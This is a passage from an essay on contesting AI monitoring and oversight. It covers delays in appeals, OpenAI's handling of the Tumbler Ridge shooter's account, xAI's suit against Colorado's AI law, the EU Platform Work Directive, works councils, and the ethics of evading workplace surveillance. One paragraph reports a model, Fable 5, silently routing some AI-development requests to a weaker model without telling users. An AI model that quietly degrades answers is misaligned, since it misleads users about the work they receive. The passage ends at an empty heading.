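Even if detection rules stay secret, contesting a decision takes time. If an appeal suspends the sanction, a man who has threatened his former girlfriend keeps the account in which he discussed her habits until someone hears his case. She could be killed during the delay, and she may not know that there is an appeal. That is a far worse harm than the work a wrongly banned user loses while waiting. People who would shield oversight conclude that the provider should act on a credible threat before hearing an appeal, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

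Appeals also take up the time of people who could be looking for threats. Suppose a team can examine 500 cases a day and receives 400 flagged conversations and 100 appeals. If appeals rise to 300 a day, the backlog grows by 200 cases daily. After 30 days it reaches 6,000 cases, or 12 days' work, and a new threat could wait that long if reviewers take cases in order. They could review flagged conversations first, but then appeals would wait even longer, including those from innocent users. Hiring more reviewers solves the problem only if there is funding and enough people can do the job. An organised group could cause such a backlog on purpose, particularly now that a chatbot can draft an appeal in seconds.

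The argument about delay applies mainly to sanctions that prevent imminent harm. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system poses no danger to anyone while a reviewer rechecks the file.

### Tumbler Ridge

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, best shows what third parties stand to lose. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes what happened inside OpenAI beforehand. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police.

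The managers decided against a referral. OpenAI's threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company said the account's activity did not meet it. OpenAI banned the account.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then apparently herself. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. At least 25 other people were wounded. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack and, once her name was public, discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban.

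The Wall Street Journal's report caused a political dispute. Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, and ministers threatened to change the law quickly if the company did not improve its procedures (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter on 26 February that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under its newer criteria, which no longer required a user to have discussed a target, a means and a time (O'Leary, 2026).

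In her letter, she dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of the revision came before the ministers intervened. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort" and told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds".

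OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits in early September, and that Eby blamed the lawsuits on OpenAI walking away from mediation. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, accusing OpenAI and Altman of negligence and of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. It wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and changes to ChatGPT. Its complaint alleges that the reviewers considered the threat credible and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leadership overruled them. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the company had refused to show provincial officials the conversations.

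In the terms used so far, monitoring worked but oversight failed. Van Rootselaar could have appealed her ban. The students had far more at stake, but they could not appeal the decision not to refer the case because they didn't know about it. A procedure open only to the person under suspicion would have excluded them.

The case doesn't show that a right to appeal endangers people, however. No appeal appears in the public accounts. OpenAI cited its threshold and the user's privacy, and has not said that it kept quiet for fear of a complaint. Its privacy policy for Canadian users already allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public. If anything, the managers who refused to call the police faced too little challenge. Some employees objected but lacked the authority to make the referral themselves.

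A call to the police might not have prevented the killings either. The province claims in its suit only that it "could have". The police already knew the family, and Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions earlier contact over mental health and firearms, which a coroner's inquest may examine. The case also doesn't show what the right threshold for calling would be. That would depend on how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

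### A company that challenged its overseers

The fourth claim is about regulated firms, which can afford lawsuits that individuals can't. The facial recognition company Clearview AI has fought privacy regulators in court, and the first major American dispute over a general AI law followed a similar pattern. In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, which covered AI systems used for important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and businesses that used the systems had to assess their effects every year. Jacobs notes in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law* that the original law also let people challenge decisions that went against them.

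Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026, before the state's AI Act took effect. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. xAI claimed that the law would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to make its chatbot, Grok, conform to Colorado's views on contested subjects. It also objected that key terms were vague, that the law regulated activity outside Colorado, and that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. A supporter of contestability should take some of these objections seriously, since a vague law gives officials a lot of discretion over the firm.

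The US government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later, at the request of all the parties, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The court did not decide whether any of xAI's arguments were correct. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement law passed in that session and forbids new investigations.

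Colorado then repealed the law. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the replacement, signed on 14 May, dropped the duty of care, the risk management programme, the yearly impact assessment and the duty to report problems to the attorney general. People can still learn that an automated system influenced a decision against them, correct inaccurate data and ask for human review. But only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and the court order restrains him.

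The lawsuit was only one cause of the retreat. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the governor and the technology industry had wanted revisions since he signed the law in 2024. In March, before xAI sued, he published a proposal to remove the bias audits. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* also describes Weiser as already sceptical of the law, which may help explain why he agreed to the pause.

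Businesses kept contesting the new version. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to delay the obligations until at least twelve months after the final rules. He acknowledged that the state had already made some changes in response to earlier comments. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state adopted its final rules in November, and their adoption gave xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction.

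The magistrate judge wrote that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". That was reasonable at the time, because the old law had not taken effect and legislators were expecting to replace it. But the new law applies from 1 January 2027. If the court hasn't ruled by then, a company could ignore a rejected job applicant's request for human review, and Weiser could not investigate. The applicant, who has no part in the lawsuit, would have a right to contest the decision, but nobody could enforce that right because a company had challenged the law.

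Firms also lose some of these challenges. In July 2026, xAI sued to stop a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people. A federal judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Two cases are too few to show that the richest parties contest oversight most often, but the Colorado case shows that a firm can get oversight suspended without winning the case.

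### Allowing challenges without disabling oversight

Supporters of contestation have four main replies, each of which would limit the right to contest in order to protect oversight. The simplest, which *Mathews* suggests, is that the provider acts first and reviews the sanction soon afterwards. Under Colorado's replacement law, the company likewise decides first, and the person can then ask for a review by someone with the authority to override the decision. Draft rules from October would have given companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 to complete the review.

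Regulated firms can also be required to comply with a rule while they challenge it, as xAI was with Minnesota's ban. In Colorado, however, enforcement stopped first. Later review works badly when nobody can undo the sanction, as with an armed police visit. It also doesn't help the next victim of a decision not to act, in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

Another reply is to give reasons without revealing how violations are detected. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) distinguishes revealing a system's decisions from revealing how it reached them. In its stylised model, revealing only the decisions is safer and provides the minimum needed for accountability, while revealing the process builds more trust but makes the system easier to game. A provider could tell a banned user which rule they broke and in which conversation, but keep the classifier's threshold secret.

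Anthropic adopted a version of this in June 2026, after a dispute about its model Fable 5. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. A researcher using it to build another AI system could receive answers from a less capable model without knowing. AI researchers protested, and the day after the model's release Anthropic said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8, and that developers using its programming interface would receive a reason for any refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

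Anthropic kept the restriction because it still wanted to stop people from using the model to build competing systems and to stop foreign adversaries from improving their AI. It evidently decided it could tell users about each downgrade without giving up the safeguard. Users could then at least tell a restricted answer from a poor one, and complain about it. Some critics had wanted more, including Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who thought everyone outside the leading laboratory should have access to its top model for such work.

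Notifying users has a drawback, because each visible downgrade gives them another example from which to infer the rule, as applicants did from loan decisions in Ghalme and colleagues' work. A few examples help an honest user understand a mistake, but a determined adversary with thousands of them may find the boundary. Silence is therefore easier to defend when a provider is watching one dangerous user than as standard practice for researchers in general. Colorado's law avoids the problem more crudely, by excluding cybersecurity measures, fraud prevention and compliance with economic sanctions from the decisions it covers, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). This protects detection methods but also leaves people whom a fraud system wrongly flags without the law's rights.

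If even partial reasons would reveal too much, a security-cleared advocate could see the evidence on the person's behalf. Britain introduced such lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997 for immigration cases involving secret national security evidence. They can challenge the evidence in a closed hearing, but once they have seen it they generally can't discuss the case with the person they are defending. An innocent person may therefore have a good explanation and never learn that it matters. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. Special advocates can therefore make up for some secrecy, but the person still needs to be given some reasons.

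Hiring a cleared lawyer for every closed chatbot account would be too expensive. It makes more sense when a person faces arrest or the loss of benefits because of a secret detection method. Advocates could also examine a sample of ordinary bans to see whether a classifier keeps making the same mistake. A less familiar use is to have an advocate speak for potential victims when a provider is about to decide against calling the police. In June 2025, some OpenAI employees argued for calling the police in such a case, but they answered to the managers who made the decision. An outside advocate would be more independent, but one whose job is to argue for referrals might also push providers into reporting many harmless users.

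The last reply is to penalise abusive appeals. OpenAI's terms allow it to act against people who misuse its complaints process, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Such penalties can deter people from flooding reviewers with copies of the same complaint. But they become unfair if a provider treats losing an appeal as evidence of abuse, because honest users who don't know why they were flagged will often argue the wrong point.

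Charging everyone a fee would be worse, because a non-refundable $50 fee would deter a subscriber with $40 worth of work at stake, even one certain to win, but not a company like xAI. Penalties for abuse wouldn't have affected the Colorado case either, since xAI raised serious constitutional questions and the state agreed to the pause. A court could do more for the people a law protects by keeping it in force during a challenge, unless the firm shows that it would suffer irreparable harm.

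## The case for collective representation in place of individual appeals

Advocates of collective representation argue that the main weakness of individual appeals is that they can succeed without changing the rule. At its strongest, their position is that representation by unions, elected councils or associations should replace individual appeals, though the laws that come closest to this combine the two.

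Suppose a warehouse with 400 pickers, who collect goods from the shelves, introduces an AI system that scores each picker's productivity from scanner records. Pickers get a warning after a week of low scores and can be dismissed after three warnings. In the first month, the system flags 50 people. One of them appeals because she knows she worked hard. A supervisor checks her records, finds that she collected fewer items than most of her colleagues, and upholds the warning.

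The system gave warnings to 20 of the 40 pickers in the heavy-goods aisles, but to only 30 of the 360 who work elsewhere. Heavy-goods pickers are six times as likely to get a warning because the system counts items and ignores their weight. One picker's file doesn't show this pattern, but a representative with the totals for each aisle would spot it quickly.

### What an appeal leaves out

Part of the problem is that an appeal can burden one person more than it benefits them, even when the group would gain overall. Suppose that challenging the weight error would take time and worry that a picker values at $100, and that correcting it is worth $80 to each of the 40 people in the heavy-goods aisles. Nobody gains by acting alone, although the correction is worth $3,200 to the group. If each of them pays $2.50 towards a representative, their contributions cover the $100 and the challenge goes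 ahead.

People have reasons other than money for not bringing claims. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, mentions procedural barriers and fear of reprisals. Pickers can compare warnings in the canteen, but the preamble adds that people who work through apps have no common workplace where they can get to know each other.

By the time the picker appeals, the company has also bought the software, decided what to count and set the threshold for a warning. She can argue that her score is wrong, but an appeal is poorly suited to arguing that the company should use scores only to plan shifts, or score teams instead of individuals. Representatives can bargain over these choices while the company can still easily change its plans.

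An independent auditor could also have found the weight error, so the need for aggregate data is a reason to show the data to someone competent, who needn't be a union official. But bargaining over purposes requires authority that an auditor lacks. An auditor can report that the system treats one aisle more harshly, but can't agree to closer monitoring in return for shorter shifts. The people who will live with that bargain should make it themselves or choose who makes it for them.

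### Four degrees of influence

How much representation helps depends on what the representatives can do. The standard scale is the eight-rung ladder in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programmes. On the two lowest rungs (manipulation and therapy), officials hold meetings to engineer support or to cure people of their objections. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, people may receive information and give their views but can't make anyone act on them. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give people a real share in decisions.

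Four arrangements matter most for monitoring at work:

| Representatives are | Arnstein's rung | If they object to a new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed | Informing | Management can go ahead |
| Consulted | Consultation | Management must discuss the objection, then can go ahead |
| Co-deciding | Partnership | Management must wait until both sides agree or a neutral body settles the dispute |
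| Holding a veto | Delegated power | Management can't go ahead |

The ladder ranks arrangements by power, but a higher rung doesn't necessarily produce better monitoring, since representatives can also make bad decisions.

### The Platform Work Directive, step by step

The Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise people's work through an app and use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them. It presumes that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employment status matters because most of the collective rights belong to employees' representatives, who can be union officials or people the workers freely elect.

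Under the articles that the European Union adopted, representation works like this:

1. *Assessing the risks (Article 8).* The platform assesses how its processing of personal data could harm people. It must seek the views of workers and their representatives, and give workers' representatives the finished assessment.
2. *Informing (Article 9).* By their first working day, workers receive a concise account of what the systems monitor, who gets the data, which factors count most in automated decisions and what can lead to a suspended account. Representatives receive a detailed version before the platform uses a system, before it makes changes that affect working conditions or monitoring, and whenever they ask.
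3. *Consulting (Article 13).* The platform must consult representatives on decisions likely to introduce these systems or substantially change their use. Representatives can bring in an expert of their choice where they need one. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's proportionate costs.
4. *Reviewing decisions (Articles 10 and 11).* A human being must take any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can demand an explanation, talk to a contact person and get written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She, or a representative acting for her, can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing.
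5. *Evaluating the system (Article 10).* At least every two years, the platform evaluates how individual decisions have affected people, with workers' representatives involved. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or decisions that infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent more of them, which can mean abandoning the system.
6. *Going to court (Article 19).* Representatives can bring or support proceedings for one worker or several.

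Two further provisions help workers to organise. Article 20 requires platforms to provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other and their representatives, and bars platforms from monitoring what they write there. Article 7 bans some practices, including processing data about people's emotional state and predicting whether they will exercise rights such as collective bargaining.

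The courier has considerably stronger individual rights than a banned chatbot user, whose case OpenAI "may reassess". But the platform has two weeks from her request to reply, while it must correct a decision that infringes someone's rights within two weeks of making it. If she complains ten days after the decision, the platform could reply on time and still be ten days past the deadline for the correction.

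The collective rights reach the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. The Directive takes its definition of consultation from a 2002 EU law, which describes it as an exchange of views and a dialogue. The platform has to listen before it decides, but it doesn't need the representatives' agreement. The two-yearly evaluation has more force because bad findings oblige the platform to act, but the platform conducts the evaluation, and the Directive doesn't define how far representatives must be "involved". Fines for breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can reach the ceiling in the EU's data protection law, €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each country sets its own penalty for a failure to consult.

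Genuinely self-employed couriers have fewer rights than employed ones. Under Article 15, their representatives can receive information and request reviews where personal data is at stake, but have no right to be consulted or to take part in the evaluation. Where employed workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly, so they are informed but not consulted.

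Most EU countries haven't yet put any of this into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026), which relays the same survey, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted only three, leaving out Lithuania.

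Eight governments, including Germany's, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The organisation suspects that some are waiting for the EU to weaken the Directive, as employers' groups have requested. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. Until a government passes its national law, a courier generally can't enforce the Directive against a private platform, because EU directives bind governments directly but bind companies only through national law.

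An ordinary warehouse would fall outside the Directive even in Estonia, because it employs its own staff and isn't a platform. Yet EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, found that algorithmic management is spreading widely across traditional sectors. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) made recommendations to the Commission on workplaces in general. industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions, wants a directive that provides for negotiated solutions and outside expertise. This would go further than the platform rules if employers had to reach an agreement.

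### German works councils and Australian inspectors

German law already gives some warehouse workers a collective say in how they are monitored. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which is separate from the union. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so software that only logs who did what can qualify.

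The employer must reach an agreement with the council before using the system. If they can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement. The council can hold the system up only until the board rules, and it may lose, so it doesn't have a true veto, though people sometimes call it one. Since 2021 the law has also treated an expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one.

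Co-determination has gaps. Most German workplaces have no works council, and their employees have none of these powers unless they elect one. The right also depends on who does the monitoring. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts in a browser. The provider might record what employees typed, but the employer couldn't see it and so wasn't monitoring them.

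In February 2026, New South Wales, Australia, passed a workplace safety law that gives unions the power to inspect "digital work systems", meaning algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) also requires a business to consider whether allocating work through such a system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics or excessive surveillance.

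Union officials with a safety permit could already inspect any system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, as SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains. The new law lets them require "reasonable assistance" from the employer. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects this to include system data, explanations of the system's logic and demonstrations of how it allocates or monitors work. This assistance could make a big difference, because an official given only a login is unlikely to learn much.

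In OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026), the secretary of Unions NSW called the law a "breakthrough for hundreds of thousands of workers". In HR Leader's *The legal implications of the Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026), the head of the Business Council of Australia complained of "intrusive union access", and a lawyer noted fears of damaging incursions into employers' IT systems. Late amendments required union officials to give 48 hours' notice and follow guidelines from the safety regulator. The power can't take effect until at least a month after those guidelines are published, and in mid-2026 the regulator was still consulting on them.

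Inspection is hard to place on Arnstein's ladder. It can yield better information than a document the employer has written, but it requires a suspected breach of safety law, so a union official who thinks hourly scoring is demeaning but safe can't use it. It also gives the union no say over what the system is for.

### The warehouse on each rung

If the warehouse only has to *inform* representatives, it tells them that the system counts items per hour and what triggers a warning. A careful representative asks whether the system accounts for the items' weight. Management can ignore the question and switch the system on, and the 20 heavy-goods pickers get warnings. They are still better off than before, because the representative can tell them why they were flagged and supply the totals for each aisle when they appeal.

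If the warehouse has to *consult*, the representatives can bring in an expert. She runs the system on last year's scanner records and finds that it would have flagged half the people in the heavy-goods aisles. Management will probably correct this, since it gains nothing from punishing productive staff. But the representatives also ask for a promise that scores will never lead to dismissal. Management hears them out and refuses, because the threat of dismissal makes people work faster. Consultation works well for catching mistakes that both sides want to fix, but much less well where their interests conflict.

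Under *co-decision*, management can't switch the system on until it has dealt with the dismissal question. The two sides might agree to adjust scores for weight, use them to plan shifts but not to discipline anyone, and delete them after 30 days. They can also bargain over pace. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Workplace Safety* warns that algorithmic targets may push workers to rates they can't sustain, causing fatigue and repetitive strain injuries. If the talks fail, a neutral chair may cast the deciding vote. This process causes delays, some of which will hold up harmless software.

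Representatives with a *veto* can refuse outright. That protects the pickers from unfair scoring, but it could also block a version that would have shown supervisors making new recruits work at a dangerous pace. The people who would have benefited may have no vote. In a care home, for instance, staff might veto monitoring that would protect residents from abuse. A veto holder also doesn't have to give reasons, which is the same fault republicans find in an unchecked employer.

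Co-decision therefore looks like the best of the four where monitoring can lead to people losing pay or their job. Consultation may be enough for software that only tracks whether the conveyor belts are running. A veto is hard to defend as a general power. If a practice is bad enough that workers should always be able to block it, the law can ban it for everyone, as the Directive does with inferring couriers' emotional state.

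### When representatives and members disagree

Representatives may not share the interests of everyone they represent. Suppose the company offers all 400 pickers an extra $20 a month if their council drops its demand to adjust scores for weight. The 360 people outside the heavy-goods aisles would gain $240 a year and lose nothing, so a council that wants to be re-elected has a reason to accept. Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder is a simplification because it treats the powerless as a single group when they have competing interests.

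Employers can also promote a compliant union. The Directive's preamble cites an international convention that protects workers' organisations from employer control, and Article 22 requires states to protect representatives from retaliation. Neither protection helps when the council is independent and the majority prefers the money. Reserving a seat for workers in the heavy-goods aisles would ensure that someone raised the issue, though the other members could outvote them.

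Even a fair bargain doesn't settle every complaint. A picker with an injured wrist may still score badly after the council has won the adjustment for weight. Her colleagues' agreement to the system doesn't show that the company treated her properly, and she may never have voted for the council.

European courts have accepted a version of this point. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court struck down an arrangement, imposed by a conciliation board at an insurance company, for software to continuously record and evaluate claims handlers' work. The court held that this violated the handlers' personality rights and that the employer's interests didn't justify it. The warehouse's scoring system might fail for the same reason, even if the council approves of it.

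In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with data protection law, and that national courts can review them fully. The case began when an employee, who chaired the company's works council, objected to his employer moving staff data into a cloud system. He eventually won €200 because the company had transferred more data than the agreement allowed.

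These cases are evidence against replacing individual appeals. The Directive keeps both individual appeals and collective representation. Article 28 lets countries allow unions and platforms to agree different arrangements for consultation and for health and safety, but not for human review, which protects individual appeals from being bargained away. Keeping both also makes each more useful. Representatives can use a run of similar appeals to decide what to investigate, and the next appellant can use their aggregate data, which is better evidence than her own file.

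### People without a union

Chatbot users are harder to represent. They don't know each other, don't pay dues and can't strike. They also disagree about monitoring, and a few of them are stalkers, whom monitoring is meant to catch. An association that claimed to speak for all ChatGPT users would struggle to show that those users had authorised it.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online services authorize a non-profit body to exercise their rights for them, including the right to complain, and EU data protection law has a similar provision. A consumer association could collect complaints from banned users and look for patterns, such as a classifier that keeps flagging crime writers. Providers could help by adapting the Act's Article 20, on internal complaint handling, and letting banned users contact one another or an association, although people could also use such a channel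 to share ways of evading detection.

None of this gives users a say before a provider introduces a new classifier. A panel of randomly chosen users could give them one, with some seats for people whom threat detection protects. The panel could examine the classifier's criteria in confidence, which would limit the risk of leaks. But it would only be advisory unless the provider agreed to be bound by its conclusions.

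### Consultation as cover

A company that consults its workers and ignores them may end up better off than one that never asked, because it can tell critics that the workforce took part. Sloane, Moss and colleagues call this participation-washing in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They observe that people already contribute to AI systems without recognition or pay, for example by labeling images to prove they are human. Asking for their opinions can extract more unpaid work without giving them any power. The paper's recommendations include treating participation as work and recording its failures so that others can learn from them.

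The criticism fits the Directive's weakest points. A platform could give representatives a long technical document, hold one meeting, introduce the system as planned and truthfully report that it had consulted them. *Regulating AI in the Workplace*, a conference paper on the Directive and the EU's AI Act, makes the related complaint that the AI Act lets the industry assess itself while failing to empower workers and their representatives.

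Representatives can make participation-washing harder. They can insist on seeing the system before the company signs a contract, publish their objections along with management's answers, and ask at the next evaluation which of their proposals the company adopted. If the company adopts none for several years in a row, they have a reason to stop attending. Leaving would deny the company their apparent approval, but they would also lose the chance to catch the next weight error before the warnings go out.

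## The case for refusing or resisting some monitoring

Defenders of refusal and resistance think some monitoring should not happen on any terms. In their view, it would be wrong even if it made no mistakes, and an appeals process would only make it look acceptable. This position goes further than walking out of a consultation, because representatives who walk out may still want the monitoring to continue on better terms.

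The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to predict which workers are about to join a union. Suppose a company makes this prediction about 100 of its employees and is right about 95 of them. An appeal could help the other five, but to win, each would have to show that she wasn't planning to join, which treats joining as an offence. The 95 have the most to fear, yet they have no grounds for appeal because the company judged them correctly.

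### Oversight as part of the problem

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, in *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*, extends this argument to oversight in general. The coalition is a community group that wants to abolish police surveillance in Los Angeles. It calls audits, transparency rules and oversight bodies "surveillance bureaucracy" and says they imply that there is a correct way to watch people as long as somebody supervises it.

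Its main example is PredPol, whose software predicted crime for the Los Angeles police. The coalition says that a community campaign forced the police to drop the software, but that in the same month the police announced a new framework for using mass data, which promised "overall accountability". PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and began advertising that it made police more transparent. The coalition maintains that the police went on collecting and using data as before.

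LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, another essay by the coalition, discusses a police system for scoring "chronic offenders". Nearly half the people it targeted were Black, in a city where less than a tenth of residents are. The coalition wants the scoring abolished, not made fairer as an auditor might ask, because it sees the system as a means of racial control. CounterPunch's *Police Bureaucracy and Abolition* (2020) argues that any legislation should ban particular forms of surveillance instead of creating a bureaucracy to regulate them.

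These examples show that police and their suppliers can adopt the language of reform. They are weaker evidence that oversight makes surveillance harder to end, since the campaign against PredPol succeeded in a city that already had a police commission. Someone whom the police score wrongly today benefits from a review, even if the scoring ought to stop. She can appeal and campaign for a ban at the same time, unless campaigners have to drop their demand for a ban to get an appeals process.

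The argument is strongest when monitoring has an objectionable purpose, such as predicting union membership. It is harder to extend to monitoring for threats of murder, because most people who complain about such monitoring agree with its purpose but object to how providers carry it out.

### Refusing openly

People who object to monitoring can refuse it openly, evade it covertly or leave. In *Informed Refusal* (2016), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin studied open refusal in medicine and genetics, where researchers must obtain informed consent. She thinks this requirement treats informing people as a step towards getting their permission, and she wants institutions to expect that people who understand a proposal may decline it.

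One of her cases closely resembles AI monitoring. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began using DNA and isotope tests to check where asylum seekers came from. Somalis fleeing persecution could get asylum, but the agency scheduled applicants for deportation if the tests indicated they were Kenyan. Giving samples was officially voluntary, but if someone refused, the caseworker could "draw a negative inference" about their credibility, provided there was other compelling evidence of deception.

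Geneticists protested that the tests couldn't establish nationality. Benjamin's objection would apply even to a perfect test, because a choice is coercive if the institution penalises people for one of the answers. Few asylum seekers could risk objecting, and mostly refugee advocates and scientists did it for them. Benjamin concludes that institutions must protect refusal instead of relying on vulnerable people to be brave. An employer offering a voluntary stress monitor, for example, would have to ensure that managers never learned who declined.

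People can also refuse further use of data they have already handed over. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American people, gave blood to researchers because they hoped to learn why diabetes was killing so many of them. Geneticists also used the samples for research that the consent forms didn't mention, and a Havasupai delegation later collected the blood from Arizona State University. Chatbot users could similarly demand that a provider delete conversations it had started using for a new purpose.

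Benjamin doesn't treat resistance as good in itself. She points out that people can refuse only what somebody has offered them, so refusal doesn't help people whom institutions neglect.

### Breaking rules in public and in secret

Open refusal sometimes means breaking a law. The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of when this is justified in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. The people involved accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general. Rawls set three conditions:

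1. The injustice is substantial and clear, such as a denial of basic liberties.
2. People have appealed to the majority in good faith by normal means, and failed.
3. If several groups have equally good grounds for disobedience, they limit it so that together they don't undermine respect for the law.

Rawls was writing about laws in a nearly just society. An employer's tracking policy and a chatbot's terms of service are not laws, so breaking them may be easier to justify, although it can still mean breaking a promise.

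Covert evasion isn't civil disobedience on this definition because it isn't public. Rawls called it "conscientious evasion" when people do it on principle. He gave the example of secretly violating fugitive slave laws, where announcing that you were hiding people who had escaped slavery would have exposed them to recapture.

The political scientist James Scott showed why people without power often resist in secret. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he described poor villagers in Malaysia who depended on richer neighbours for work and land. They seldom protested openly, but they worked slowly, pretended not to understand and pilfered. Scott was mainly explaining this behaviour, which doesn't justify it. But his work suggests that asking such people to complain publicly before they resist may mean asking them to give up their livelihood.

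The moral argument comes from the philosopher Candice Delmas, who argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that the reasons people usually give for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to support justice, can also require them to resist injustice. She says this resistance may be covert, but it must respect other people's basic interests and be the least harmful option that would work.

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum developed more specific tests in *Obfuscation* (2015). Obfuscation means deliberately adding misleading or confusing information to interfere with surveillance. They defend its use by people who can't realistically opt out and don't know what others will do with their data. They ask whether the purpose is good enough to justify deception and whether a method with fewer drawbacks would work. They also consider who might be harmed, since obfuscation can waste shared resources,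 spoil data that others rely on, or benefit one person while leaving people who don't use it worse off.

### The worker and the productivity tracker

Suppose the warehouse from the previous section starts recording every pause longer than two minutes. One picker finds this degrading and secretly keeps some of her breaks out of the record. The warehouse has no works council, and the company has dismissed people who complained.

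She can't meet Rawls's publicity requirement without risking her job. On Delmas's view, her evasion could still be justified, because a few minutes' rest is a reasonable purpose and she has no safer way to get it.

Whether her evasion passes Brunton and Nissenbaum's tests depends partly on how the tracker works. If anyone who pauses for more than 30 minutes a day gets a warning, her evasion doesn't harm her colleagues. But if the 40 pickers with the longest pauses get warnings, a colleague gets one in her place. Her evasion would also be harder to defend in a German warehouse with a works council that could force the company to negotiate, or if the tracker existed to keep pickers away from moving forklifts.

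### The security researcher and the hosted model

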